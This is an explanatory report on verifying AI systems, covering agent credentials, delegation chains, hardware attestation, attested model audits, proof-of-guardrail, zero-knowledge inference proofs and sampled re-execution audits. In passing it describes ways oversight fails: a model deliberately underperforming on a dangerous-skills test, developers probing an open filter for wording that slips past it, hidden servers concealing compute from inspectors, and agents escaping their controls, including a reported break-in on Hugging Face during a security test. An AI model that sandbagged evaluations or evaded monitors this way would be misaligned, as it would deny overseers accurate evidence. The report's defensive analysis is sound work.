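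A longer trust list lets the supplier deal with more strangers but also exposes it to more of the list-keeper's mistakes. W3C warns about this weakness in the certificate system used on the web, where trust in one authority extends to everyone that authority approves. W3C's own model assumes that a verifier trusts an issuer either directly or not at all, although people can build longer chains of trust on top of it.

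### Showing only part of a credential

If the supplier sees that the agent can spend £5,000, it may quote £4,900 for parts worth £800. The agent can avoid this by proving that it can pay for the order without revealing its limit. To allow this, the bank can add another claim, "may spend at least £1,000", and let the agent choose which claims to show, which is called selective disclosure.

One method uses salted hashes. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out the internet standard for it, known as SD-JWT. For each claim, the bank generates a long random number called a salt. As IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), an earlier draft, explains, the issuer hashes the salt together with the name and value of the claim. The bank signs the hashes and gives the agent the claims and salts. With invented and shortened numbers, the three claims might look like this:

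| Claim | Salt | Hash the bank signs | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for: Firm X | 9f2c | a41e | Claim, salt and hash |
| May spend at least £1,000: yes | 71d8 | 0b97 | Claim, salt and hash |
| Spending limit: £5,000 | c3a5 | e6d2 | Hash only |

The supplier hashes the first two claims with their salts, gets a41e and 0b97, and finds both among the hashes the bank signed. It cannot work out the spending limit from e6d2, because the salt prevents guessing, as the random number does in a commitment.

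The supplier can still see a third hash, which suggests that the agent is hiding something, although the bank can disguise this by adding dummy hashes. A more serious problem is that the bank's signature is the same every time the agent shows the credential, so two suppliers who compare records can tell that they dealt with the same agent, even if it showed them different claims. The bank could issue fifty copies with different salts and keys, for the agent to use once each. This would stop the suppliers from matching their records with each other, but they could still match them with those of the bank, which made all fifty copies.

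BBS signatures avoid this without extra copies. In a draft specification from the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, the issuer signs all the claims with one constant-size signature. The agent keeps that signature private and uses fresh random numbers to create a zero-knowledge proof that it has the bank's signature on a set of claims that includes the two it is revealing. The supplier checks the proof against the bank's public key. The proof reveals nothing about the spending limit or the signature, and it is different each time, so neither the bank nor other suppliers can recognise it.

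BBS cannot hide what the agent chooses to reveal. If the agent tells two suppliers that it acts for Firm X, they can match their records by that name. They could also match them by an unusual issuer, the agent's internet address or the entry number on a revocation list. BBS is therefore more useful for proving claims that many people share, such as being over 18, than for buying parts on behalf of a named firm.

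Some verifiers, such as a shop that allows one free trial per customer, also have good reason to recognise a returning visitor. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) addresses this problem. A pseudonym that stays the same at one shop but differs at every other would let the shop enforce its rule without letting shops combine their records.

BBS is less mature than salted hashes. The July 2026 overview by Bernstein and colleagues lists W3C's BBS scheme as a candidate standard, waiting for the underlying specification to be finished. Saavedra Martinez's prototype accepts credentials with BBS signatures but does not check them, because of limits in the available software.

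### Passing authority on

Suppose the purchasing agent hires a freight agent to arrange delivery, and the freight agent hires a booking agent to reserve a van. The van company needs to know that the booking agent's authority traces back through the freight and purchasing agents to Firm X's bank.

Each agent can sign a grant for the next, which Saavedra Martinez calls a Delegation Grant. The booking agent shows the van company the whole chain:

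| Who signs | Who receives authority | Limit | Purpose | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Purchasing agent | £5,000 | Parts and freight | 31 March |
| Purchasing agent | Freight agent | £1,000 | Freight | 15 March |
| Freight agent | Booking agent | £200 | Van hire | 10 March |

Each grant must be no broader than the one before it. In symbols, scope(Gᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the i-th grant in the chain. The rule applies to every part of the grant, so if the booking agent's grant lasted until 20 March, the van company should reject it even though £200 is below £1,000. Without this rule, the freight agent could get around its own limit by creating a helper, signing it a grant for £4,000 and spending the money through it.

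The van company also has to check that each grant has the required fields, a valid signature and current dates, and has not been revoked. It then checks that the booking agent holds the private key matching the last grant, and that the chain contains no loops and leads back to an issuer it accepts. If the bank revokes the purchasing agent's credential, the booking agent loses its authority too, but the van company will notice only if it checks the status of every link.

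The narrowing rule works well for permissions such as reading a file, but not for spending limits. The purchasing agent could sign grants of £5,000 to ten different freight agents. Each chain would pass the check because no grant exceeds the original limit, but together the freight agents could spend £50,000, so somebody still has to keep a running total.

Long chains are also hard to check in practice. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a person. OAuth, the system behind many "allow this app to access your account" buttons, handles a single step well but not several in a row. They say the gap exists because no widely used format carries a chain that others can verify, and because services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. Software can check that £200 is less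 than £1,000, but it cannot check whether "van hire" falls within "freight" unless both sides use the same definitions.

### Cost and use so far

Xu and colleagues tested a credential system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering an agent's DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices from December 2024 to November 2025. The average credential took up 1.23 kilobytes. Checking another agent's identity and credentials took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain and the network. A system without a blockchain could avoid much of this delay. Saavedra Martinez began with the idea of building on a blockchain but decided to make it optional.

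These figures leave out what is probably the largest cost, which is paying staff to check whether the claims are true. A real bank would have to do this, but the issuer in the test only filled in a template and signed it.

The main standards are now in place, and W3C published the First Public Working Draft of the next version of its data model, 2.1, in April 2026. The largest planned use is the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app in which people can keep official credentials. EU Regulation 2024/1183 gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. Otsuka and colleagues note that the EU designed the wallet for citizens, not AI agents, but that its cryptography could be extended to agents acting for citizens.

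The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the 20-character codes that banks use to identify companies, launched digital credentials for organisations in 2022. These can show that a company exists and that a person holds a particular role in it. The European Commission proposed a wallet for businesses in November 2025.

Most firms do not yet give each agent its own credential. According to *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% let agents share API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share a key, a supplier cannot tell which of them placed an order, and the firm cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all ten.

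### Tracking and exclusion

Privacy advocates worry that credentials will make it easier to track people. A barman who glances at a driving licence soon forgets the name, but a website can store a digital credential forever and match it with other records. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, by W3C's own technical advisers, warns that government-issued credentials on the web have great potential to cause harm, partly because they make it so easy for websites to get proof of legal identity. Sites that now let people read anonymously might start to require a name.

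Supporters reply that today's systems can be worse for privacy. When someone signs in to a website through a large technology company, the company can see which site it is. W3C's design separates the issuer from the holder, so a person can show a credential without involving the issuer. Selective disclosure and shared revocation lists further reduce what each side learns.

This answers the worry about issuers better than the worry about websites. Selective disclosure lets a person hide their name, but a website can refuse to serve anyone who does, and only law or competition can prevent that. The EU's regulation requires organisations to register what data they intend to request from wallets and forbids them to ask for more, which should help if regulators enforce it.

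The other objection is that some people and firms cannot get credentials. A person without a birth certificate may be unable to get an official identity document, and a small workshop may have no bank willing to vouch for its agent. If verifiers distrust anyone without a credential, those people and firms could end up worse off than before credentials existed.

Anyone can issue credentials under W3C's model, so a charity or trade association could vouch for people whom banks and governments do not serve. But these credentials are useful only if verifiers accept them, and a supplier has little reason to investigate a small charity in another country for one £800 order.

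A better remedy is to keep other ways of proving the same thing. The EU's regulation makes the wallet voluntary and forbids disadvantaging non-users in access to services or work. This protects people without credentials but limits the savings, because fraudsters can use the other route too, so organisations have to keep paying for the slower checks they hoped credentials would replace.

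## How a chip can attest to the program it ran

Firm X's bank can sign a credential stating how much the firm's purchasing agent may spend, but the bank does not know what software the agent is running when it places an order. The chip running that software can provide this evidence in a hardware attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program loaded on the chip and, if the program adds it, the program's output. The attestation comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's memory even from the machine's operator. A customer can therefore check which program is running on a supplier's server without visiting the supplier or seeing its data.

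### From power-on to signature

WhatsApp relies on hardware attestation to run AI on private messages. The app encrypts messages between phones so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But the models that summarise unread messages are usually too large for a phone, so a server has to read the messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta updated in October 2026, describes how a phone checks the server first:

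1. When the server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. This hash is the measurement. The measured software then checks the hashes of whatever it loads next, up to the application.
2. The phone sends a nonce. Software in the TEE generates a new key pair and gives the security processor a hash that covers the nonce and the new public key.
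3. The security processor signs the measurement, the firmware's version numbers and that hash, using a key that only this chip has.
4. The phone follows a certificate chain from the chip's key to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks the nonce, rejects outdated firmware, and checks a signed proof that the internet company Cloudflare has entered the server's software in a public log.
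5. The phone opens an encrypted connection to the holder of the private key from step 2. Only the TEE holds that key, so Meta's staff cannot read the messages on the way.

Each layer of software has to measure the next one before starting it, because a malicious program already running could report the hash of a harmless one. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a chip's read-only memory measures the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), and the bootloader measures the operating system's core, or kernel. The bootloader must also be unable to change the record of its own hash.

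Many chips record what they load in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this record as tamper-evident. If the register holds r and the next program has the hash h, the chip replaces r with H(r ‖ h), the hash of the two joined together. If the register starts at 0, loading a bootloader with hash b and then a kernel with hash k leaves it at H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k). A malicious kernel has a different hash, so it leaves a different value. It can add more entries afterwards, but finding entries that produce the value the genuine kernel would have left is as hard as breaking the hash function.

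An AMD chip computes its signing key from its firmware's version numbers and a secret fused into the chip. A chip with old firmware therefore should not be able to sign as if it had installed the latest fixes.

AI models usually run on a GPU, a separate processor with its own memory, and the main chip's measurement does not cover it. In Meta's system, the protected software requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values published by the GPU's maker, NVIDIA. If they differ, the server shuts down.

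### Who does the checking

The RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues splits this work into roles. It divides the verifier's job between two parties, one that examines the evidence and one that acts on the result:

| RATS role | What it does | In WhatsApp's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | Meta's server |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with reference values and a policy | The app on the phone |
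| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | Also the app, which sends the messages or refuses |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | AMD, and NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that approved software should produce | Meta, and NVIDIA for the GPU |

The WhatsApp app checks the evidence from Meta's server, so users do not need a specialist to evaluate it. But Meta also makes the app, so a user who suspects Meta of cheating has to rely on outside researchers to inspect both.

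A measurement is a hash, so it identifies a program only to someone who knows which program has that hash. Ideally, the developer publishes the source code, and anyone can compile it and get the same hash. But compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, and so different hashes. Many verifiers therefore accept a build service's signed statement that it compiled the program from the published code.

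Meta gives researchers access to the programs its servers run but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. A log kept by Cloudflare records a hash of each private file, which makes it hard to give one user a special version unnoticed, but outsiders cannot examine what the files do. The log is weaker than some others because it is a simple list without the linked hashes that would expose a deleted entry.

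### Tying an answer to a program

A measurement identifies the program that started. To prove what it produced, the program has to put a hash of its output into the signed report. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes the computation as r = f(x, s), where f is a public program, x a public input, s a secret input and r the result. The program asks the chip to sign its measurement together with d = Hash(x, r).

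A verifier who has read the code of f knows that it computes d correctly. The operator could write another program that puts a false result into d, but that program would have a different measurement. The verifier therefore learns that f produced r from x and some secret input, without learning the secret.

### Auditing a secret model with secret questions

This is useful for testing AI models. A developer does not want to give its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to an auditor who might leak them, and the auditor does not want to give the test questions to a developer who might train the model on them. Members of the public who read the test score also cannot tell whether the model they are using is the one that was tested.

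*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that addresses all of this. A TEE starts from published code, generates a key pair and attests to its public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the auditor's code or the model from interfering with the rest of the system. The test produces a single score, which the chip signs together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The TEE then publishes the signed result in a transparency log.

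When a member of the public later uses the model, a TEE fetches the signed result from the log, hashes the model the developer has loaded and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score, and the user can keep it as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the audited model was driving at the time of an accident. The procedure would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

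They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. The enclave could not use a GPU and had little memory, so they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Its accuracy on the knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The prices below are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes:

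| Where the model ran | Price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, so using the enclave instead of a GPU cost about 48 times as much. Most of that difference comes from doing without a GPU, and very little from the protection itself. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour.

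Even the full price may be acceptable for an audit. A test that used a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20, which is small next to an auditor's salary, although it would take about six days on one machine. But to prove that the audited model is also the one answering customers, the developer has to use a TEE for every question they ask. For a service producing a billion tokens a day, that would cost $58,000 a day instead of $1,200.

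### What protection costs on a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a finished system on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements suggest it could be much smaller. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection reduced the output of NVIDIA's H100 GPU by 4–8%, and by less when the GPU handled more text at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger difference on the same type of GPU, which produced 17.7% more tokens per second without protection when running a small model and 21.1% more when running a larger one. They advise reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

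The software may explain much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVIDIA's newer B200 and found an overhead of 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with standard software. Encryption mainly slowed communication, adding about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sent, and hardly affected the GPU's arithmetic. In one test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the ratio fell to 1.04.

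Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. None of the three studies ran an attested audit, and the B200 figures leave out attestation and start-up. But those steps happen once per audit, while the overheads above apply to every token, so the figure of five times now looks too high for a long test on suitable hardware.

The newer GPUs also make it possible to audit larger models. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, protection did not extend across several GPUs, so they included a preparatory step in which a TEE compresses a large model and attests that the small version came from it. The developer can then have the small model audited and deploy the large one. This step is weak because the attestation doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and compression can change a model's answers. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on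 eight B200s, with encrypted traffic between them, at an overhead of about 3%.

Hardware can't fix a poor test. If a model deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous skills, the chip would still sign the low score. The user also has to trust the auditor and a regulator, who chose the secret questions in this design.

### Proving that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues used the same technique for a simpler claim. Many developers say their AI agent has a guardrail, a filter that checks its messages for unsafe content or false statements, but a user cannot tell whether it is switched on. An auditor could check, but would have to do so again whenever the developer changed the agent. Proof-of-Guardrail instead attests to the filter and keeps the agent private.

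The developer puts an open-source filter inside a public wrapper program and loads the program into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input, and all the agent's messages must pass through the wrapper. For each reply, the chip signs the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user's software compares the measurement with the published code and checks the hash.

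Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. To test the checks, they changed a line of the filter's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation a hundred times and the agent's reply a hundred times. The checks caught every change.

The filter and the agent took 34% longer on average inside the TEE than outside it. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The TEE needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because all of its software had to fit in memory. The ordinary machine was tiny, so the increase in dollars was small, from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, or from about $7.50 to $138 a month.

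These prices do not include running the AI models, because outside companies hosted them and the wrapper called them over the internet. The attestation therefore proves only that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard 3, the filter's model. Anyone relying on the attestation must still trust that the service ran that model.

The filter also caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a set of real conversations, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A user could therefore hold a valid proof for a reply that the filter should have stopped. Because the filter is open source, a malicious developer can also test messages against it in private until they find wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows a genuine proof along with false advice, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

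The proof shows which developers run the filter, which is useful if most unsafe agents come from carelessness. It reveals little about developers' intentions, because a dishonest developer can run the filter as easily as a well-meaning one. Jin and colleagues propose that users insist on filters that researchers have tested and recommended, which would at least make it harder for a dishonest developer to find a way past them.

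### What the measurement leaves out

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how easily those measurements can be incomplete. The security firm examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe.

In one case, the server loaded a file of settings after the measurement. A dishonest employee could have added a setting that made the server load an extra program, which might have copied every message to another machine. The measurement would not have changed, so phones would still have accepted the server. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and blocks the dangerous ones.

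The measurement also left out the tables that list the attached hardware for the operating system. The machine's operator could have used false tables to describe a fake device with permission to read the TEE's memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, so changing them now changes the measurement.

Other problems were in how phones checked the attestation. They accepted the firmware's own report of its version, which compromised firmware could falsify, instead of reading the version from the certificate signed by AMD. The attestation also contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world.

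Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It gave reasons for leaving the remaining eight, which were all minor. Trail of Bits found no basic flaw in the idea of TEEs but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Meta had the money to hire outside experts and a strong reason to get this right, so a small firm's first attestation system probably has more gaps.

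Hashing an AI model can also go wrong. A developer who wants to hide the model's structure might hash only its list of weights. But the numbers 1 to 6 could fill a table with two rows of three or three rows of two. Both tables would have the same hash, even though models using them would calculate different things. Gloria Z warns that a scheme like this can let two very different models share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

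Software can also change after the chip has measured it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running operating system can replace files without changing the start-up measurement. Developers reduce this risk by removing everything the server does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software. A measured program also might not be running. For example, a setting could keep a safety filter switched off even though its files were measured. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes its settings in the measurement and enforces them with a small program that runs before anything else.

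Even a perfect measurement leaves another gap. One physical server can host several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The operator could run an attested one that logs all its work alongside a second that logs nothing. The two are isolated from each other, so the first one's attestation would be genuine but wouldn't reveal the second.

This matters to anyone who wants to know everything a data centre is doing, such as an inspector checking an AI laboratory, but not to a WhatsApp user, whose phone sends messages only to the attested machine. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, whose operator hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part does 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ calculations, a limit in one proposed AI treaty. To catch this, inspectors would need other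 evidence, such as the data centre's power use or surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory.

### Audits with several parties

Schnabl and colleagues wrote their procedure for a particular arrangement of developer, auditor and user. A real audit may also involve a regulator, a cloud company and a second auditor, each with files to protect. *Cove*, a framework presented in 2026, is meant to spare people from designing a new procedure for every arrangement. It lets them combine separate attested computations into a longer audit.

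Blocks could connect through the hashes of their files. Suppose one TEE attests that it removed personal data from a set of medical questions and produced a file with the hash 7be1. A second attests that it tested a model on a file with the same hash and got a score of 82%. Anyone who trusts both programs can conclude that the score comes from the cleaned questions, even if different organisations ran the two steps and neither showed its files to the other.

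*Cove* describes three uses: proving that the model answering a user has a certain ability, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties check each other's capabilities. Its code is public and runs on Intel's TEEs, but the demonstration covered only a benchmark. It is still unknown how well the approach works for longer audits with many parties.

Combining several parties' files also creates a risk that attestation alone does not remove. The auditor's code needs access to the model to test it, and could try to smuggle the weights out in its results. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its attested list of participating programs and datasets does not control how data moves between them. The 2cVM design adds rules about which programs may exchange data and what data may leave the system. Schnabl and colleagues limit the damage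 more simply by releasing only one score, which can carry very little stolen information.

### A common format for the evidence

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each have their own form of attestation, so a buyer who deals with many suppliers needs software for all of them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a shared format for AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would oversee the specification so that no vendor controls it.

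A TRACE record combines facts about an agent's hardware, software, rules and actions in one signed file, using existing standards such as RATS for the roles. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on a site for sharing Python software, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments. Its fields do not all rest on equally good evidence:

| Field | In the sample | What its accuracy depends on |
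|---|---|---|
| Runtime | An AMD chip and a measurement | The chip's signature |
| Policy | A hash of the agent's rules, marked "enforce" | Whether the measured software really applies the rules |
| Tool transcript | A hash of three calls to other programs | Whether every call went through the measured software |
| Model | A Claude model and a hash of its weights | Who computed the hash |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Who labelled the data |
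| Appraisal | "Affirming" | The verifier named in the record |

An agent that uses a model over the internet cannot hash the weights itself, so the model's provider has to supply the hash. A buyer who sees one signature over the whole record could easily trust the label on the data as much as the chip's measurement.

*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports a stronger claim for the format from OPAQUE's chief executive, who said that TRACE can prove what agents actually did. The company cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It argues that written policies do not prove which controls stayed in force. The company is right about written policies, but a TRACE record covers only what passes through the measured software. An agent that escapes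 from its controls may act outside that software, and the record would then omit those actions.

The TRACE software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but downloads are a poor guide to use because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. When version 0.1 came out in June 2026, its developers called it a preview and warned that later versions might not be compatible with it.

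### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation described here depends on a root of trust at AMD, Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon. Anyone who can certify keys for one of these companies could sign a report for any program without owning a chip. An attacker who extracts the key from a genuine chip can also sign false reports. Meta therefore publishes a list of the chips it uses in an outside log, which makes a key taken from a chip not on the list less useful.

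Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers. If a verifier requires matching results from three makers' chips, a forger has to defeat all three. But the developer's weights and the auditor's questions are then inside three kinds of TEE, and a flaw in any one of them could leak the files.

Open designs would let outsiders inspect more of the hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security chips, and some Chromebooks contain chips based on such designs. An inspector still cannot easily tell whether the factory followed the design, or whether it kept a copy of the keys.

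How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. Firm X's supplier has little reason to fear that AMD would forge a report over an £800 order, but two rival governments checking each other's AI projects would have good reason to worry, especially if all the chip makers were based in one of their countries.

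## Proving a computation without trusting the chip

Hardware attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's keys. A developer that does not want to rely on those keys can publish a mathematical proof of what its computers calculated, or let an auditor repeat a random sample of the work. Without the developer's help, a customer can still run statistical tests on the answers.

### Turning a model into a proof

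In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for language models. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, which would expose a reseller who secretly substitutes a cheaper one. Such a proof takes four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
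2. It rewrites the model as arithmetic constraints, equations between whole numbers that hold only if every step of the calculation is right. Lookup tables replace functions such as exponentials.
3. It runs the model on a prompt and commits to the intermediate numbers.
4. It answers random challenges about those numbers. The answers make up the proof, which anyone can check against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

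Random challenges work because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million multiplications. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. A protocol called sumcheck extends this idea so that the verifier does not need to see the matrices.

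To keep numbers small, proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433, so a cheat could otherwise replace 5 with 2,130,706,438, which leaves the same remainder. *Sable* therefore also proves that the numbers stay within a range where this cannot happen.

### From small networks to 400 billion parameters

Early systems could handle only small models. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, zkCNN needed 88 seconds to prove the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM reached language models with 13 billion parameters, at about 15 minutes per query. As recently as March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, judged full proofs for large models still infeasible. Sable and FlashProve have since overtaken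 that judgment, and each runs on a single GPU:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32.8 billion parameters or fewer (Qwen3-32B) | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| What one proof covers | A whole reply, including random word choices and where it stops | By default, one token following up to 1,024 others |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
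| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a million tokens would cost about $16, which an auditor could easily afford. A service producing a billion tokens a day would pay about $16,000 daily to prove them all, whereas a GPU with built-in protection usually adds no more than about a fifth to the cost of running the model.

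Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scores 81.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The developer has to serve this version to customers, because otherwise the proofs apply to a model that customers aren't using.

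FlashProve's narrower coverage also leaves gaps. For example, Solberg points out that a proof would still pass if the provider cut a reply short. Sable closes this gap, but its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. It therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

### Proving a test score or a training run

A developer can use the same technique to prove how well a secret model did on a test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) orders the steps so that the developer can't prepare for the questions. The auditor first chooses how to score the test, the developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor reveals the questions only after that. The developer returns the score with a proof that the committed model earned it.

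For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving a test of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic data, so a complete audit could take longer. Unlike in an audit inside a TEE, the developer also sees the test questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

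Proving how a model was trained is much harder, because training repeats a larger calculation many thousands of times. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, needed 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 38 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves only fine-tuning, a smaller task in which a developer adjusts an existing model. Liang and colleagues instead prove what the finished model can do, which does not show what data it was trained on.

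### Repeating a random sample

An auditor who can re-run the model does not need a proof. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states could check each other's AI work by re-running it. Devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the AI servers and send the auditor only the hashes. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching data into isolated machines in its own building. These machines check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and report whether the results agree.

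Suppose a share q of the logged jobs is false. A randomly chosen job is honest with probability 1 − q, so n independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The auditor therefore catches at least one false job with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Share of jobs that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
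| 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

The chance of catching a developer who cheats depends on the number of jobs checked and the share that are false, not on the total number of jobs. If a developer runs a million similar jobs, an auditor who repeats 300 of them at random redoes only 0.03% of the work and has a 95% chance of exposing a developer who falsifies one job in a hundred. But if only one job in the million is false, the auditor has a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore deters habitual cheating much better than a single dangerous run, although the auditor can improve the odds by checking large jobs more often.

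The formula also assumes that the log is complete and that a repeat run always exposes a false job. If repeat runs expose only half of false jobs, the 95% falls to 78%. A job missing from the log can't be selected for checking, so Cankaya puts the recording devices on the cables instead of relying on the developer's records.

The developer must not be able to influence the sample either. Song's system proves only a random selection of calculations, and in one version the provider derives the selection by hashing its own commitments. A dishonest provider could keep changing the commitments until the selection missed the false work. To keep the chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the system needs 105 samples from each category of work if half of that work is false, and 691 if a tenth is. At the default setting of 105, it offers no guarantee against a provider who skips just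 under half of the work in every response.

### When honest machines disagree

Two honest runs of the same model can produce different text, even with the same settings. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order when it processes a different number of requests together. The difference is usually tiny, but if two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

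If one honest job in a thousand fails the comparison, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Cankaya warns that nobody can tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from fraud, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If auditors excuse every mismatch, developers who cheat can also blame their mismatches on faults.

One remedy is to make every run bit-for-bit identical, as *EigenAI* (2026) does, so that comparing outputs can settle a dispute. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and rolls back if the results differ.

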